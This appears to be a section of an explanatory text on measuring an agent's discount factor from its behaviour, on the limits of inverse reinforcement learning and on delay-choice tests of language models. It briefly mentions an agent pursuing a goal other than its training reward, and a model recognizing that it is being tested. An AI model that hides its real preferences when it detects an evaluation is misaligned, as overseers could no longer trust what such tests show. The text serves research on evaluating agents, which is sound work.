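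The measurement gives one or more ranges of horizons that fit the agent's behaviour. Going left in the hazard fork fits two ranges, so the agent could be either very short-sighted or very far-sighted.

Their algorithm relies on Smallwood's 1966 result that, as γ rises, the optimal policy changes in only one state at a time. The algorithm therefore compares the agent's policy only with those that differ from it in a single state. With ten states and three actions, that is 20 of the 59,049 possible policies. For each one, the algorithm solves for the values of γ at which the two policies are equally good, and keeps those at which the agent's policy is optimal. It then checks whether the policy is also optimal at a value of γ between each pair of neighbouring values, and at one above the highest.

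Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues prove that this method finds every range of γ for which the policy is optimal, up to a small tolerance when the computer solves the equations approximately. The guarantee requires a finite problem with known rewards and transition probabilities. It also assumes that the observer knows what the agent does in every state, and that the agent maximizes the discounted return with one fixed γ.

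A wide range of discount factors may fit a single policy, but observing the agent in different environments narrows the range, as changing the delay does in the delay-switch test. In simulations, an agent with γ = 0.9 adopted the optimal policy in each of 20 environments. The discount factors that fitted all 20 policies ranged from 0.87 to 0.91 in problems with 50 states. In problems with 100 states, both ends of the range rounded to 0.90.

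Trained agents are rarely exactly optimal, and a mistake in one state can mean that no γ fits. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues therefore also look for values of γ at which the policy earns nearly the highest possible value. This tolerance makes the answer less precise. In the running example, with a tolerance of 10%, going left fits any γ up to 0.863 and going right fits any γ from 0.819, so both choices fit between these values.

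### When the rewards are unknown

Both methods assume that the observer knows which rewards the agent pursues. A trained agent may pursue something other than its training reward, like the agent that learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer rewards from behaviour, but behaviour often fits several combinations of rewards and discounting. These two agents act alike in the running example:

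- Patient agent, γ = 0.99: left earns 1 and right earns 2 four steps later, worth 1.92, so it goes right.
- Impatient agent, γ = 0: left earns 1 and right earns 2 immediately, so it goes right.

Varying the delay may not tell such agents apart. Suppose a sign in s₀ shows the delay k, and the impatient agent gets an immediate reward of 2 × 0.9ᵏ for stepping right. It stops going right when the delay rises from six steps to seven, exactly like an agent with γ = 0.9 waiting for a reward of 2. They behave differently only if something else changes. If the reward at the end of the branch disappears, the patient agent stops going right once it has learned this, but the impatient one continues.

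Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove how general the problem is for agents that choose partly at random but favour better actions. Let π(a | s) be the probability of each action and λ the strength of the randomness. For any γ below 1 and any values v(s) that the observer cares to assign to the states, the reward

λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

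makes the observed policy optimal. With γ = 0 and all values set to zero, only the first term remains, so the agent simply gets more reward for the actions it takes more often. One policy in one environment therefore can't show even whether γ is zero.

Observing several agents helps to identify their rewards and discount factors. Cao and colleagues show that, under certain conditions on the environment, an observer can recover the rewards, up to an added constant, by seeing how agents with the same rewards act under two different, known discount factors. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends these conditions to agents in different environments. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) considers the harder case where the discount factors are also unknown. If the observer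 assumes the wrong discount factors, either no reward function fits the agents' behaviour or exactly one does, up to a constant, and that function may be wrong. In the paper's experiments with more than two agents, only a small set of discount factors fitted, so the observer could usually identify both the rewards and the discounting. A designer could therefore train several agents on the same reward with different values of γ, although the agents might still learn to pursue different things.

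Assuming the wrong γ can badly distort the inferred reward. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate prove that the standard methods are then not guaranteed to infer a reward with the right optimal policies, but they expected a small error in γ to do little harm. Their *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that, however small the error, the inferred reward can rank policies in an order almost unrelated to the true one.

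Potential-based shaping explains why. An observer who assumes γ = 0.89 can add 0.89Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the inferred reward without changing the predicted behaviour. But if the agent's γ is 0.9, the harmless shaping term is 0.9Φ(s′) − Φ(s), and the added term differs from it by −0.01Φ(s′). For a state with a potential of 1,000, this difference is a false penalty of 10 for entering that state. This is a worst case, and an observer who considers only simple rewards might rule it out if the true reward is also simple.

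The observer also has to know how the agent handles changes in its own preferences over time. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of an agent that discounts by 1/(1 + t) and can buy a gym membership. The rewards are −1 for buying it, −16 for exercising on the next step, and 30 for the benefit one step later. Before buying, the agent values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Once it has the membership, it values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1.

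| How the agent handles its change of preference | What it does |
|---|---|
| Keeps to its original plan | Buys the membership and exercises |
| Doesn't foresee the change | Buys the membership and goes home |
| Foresees the change | Goes home without buying |

All three agents have the same rewards and discounting. Someone who saw only the last one might conclude that it doesn't value fitness.

The paper also proves that, in nearly every episodic environment, even an observer who knows the agent's discounting can't infer enough about its rewards to predict how it would act if it discounted the next step differently. Rewards inferred from a short-sighted agent are therefore a poor guide to how it would act with a longer horizon.

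### Asking language models about delays

Researchers have given language models the kind of questions psychologists use to measure people's patience. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi et al., 2026) reports fitted hyperbolic discount rates below 0.005 for the models tested, compared with about 0.013 for people. At these rates, a reward loses half its value after more than 200 days for the models and after about 77 days for people.

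These apparent preferences were unstable. Step-by-step reasoning made a model with 4 billion parameters less patient and one with 8 billion more patient. The researchers also gave the smaller model a deadline of one to five years and a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. Only the $20,000 would arrive before the deadline, but the model chose the larger sum about half the time, depending largely on the order in which the options appeared. Among 29 other models, only leading commercial ones made the coherent choice at least 95% of the time.

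Some models may have no single switching point. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied both the delay and the extra money for waiting, and found that most models did not become steadily more willing to wait as the terms improved. The designer should therefore look at choices across the whole range of delays instead of searching for one switching point.

A model may also recognize the test. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces an exchange in which a model identified the questions as a classic experiment on discount rates and said it had answered based on how people usually decide. That explanation may be wrong, but the model's answers could still reflect what it has read about people more than how it would act itself.

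The designer also cannot compare these answers with the γ used in training, because γ applies per token or turn, and a question about a ten-year delay takes no more of either than one about tomorrow. Testing a horizon measured in turns requires a task in which the agent can either collect a small reward after the current turn or work through k more turns for a larger one. The model is also less likely to recognize the test if the choice arises as part of ordinary work.
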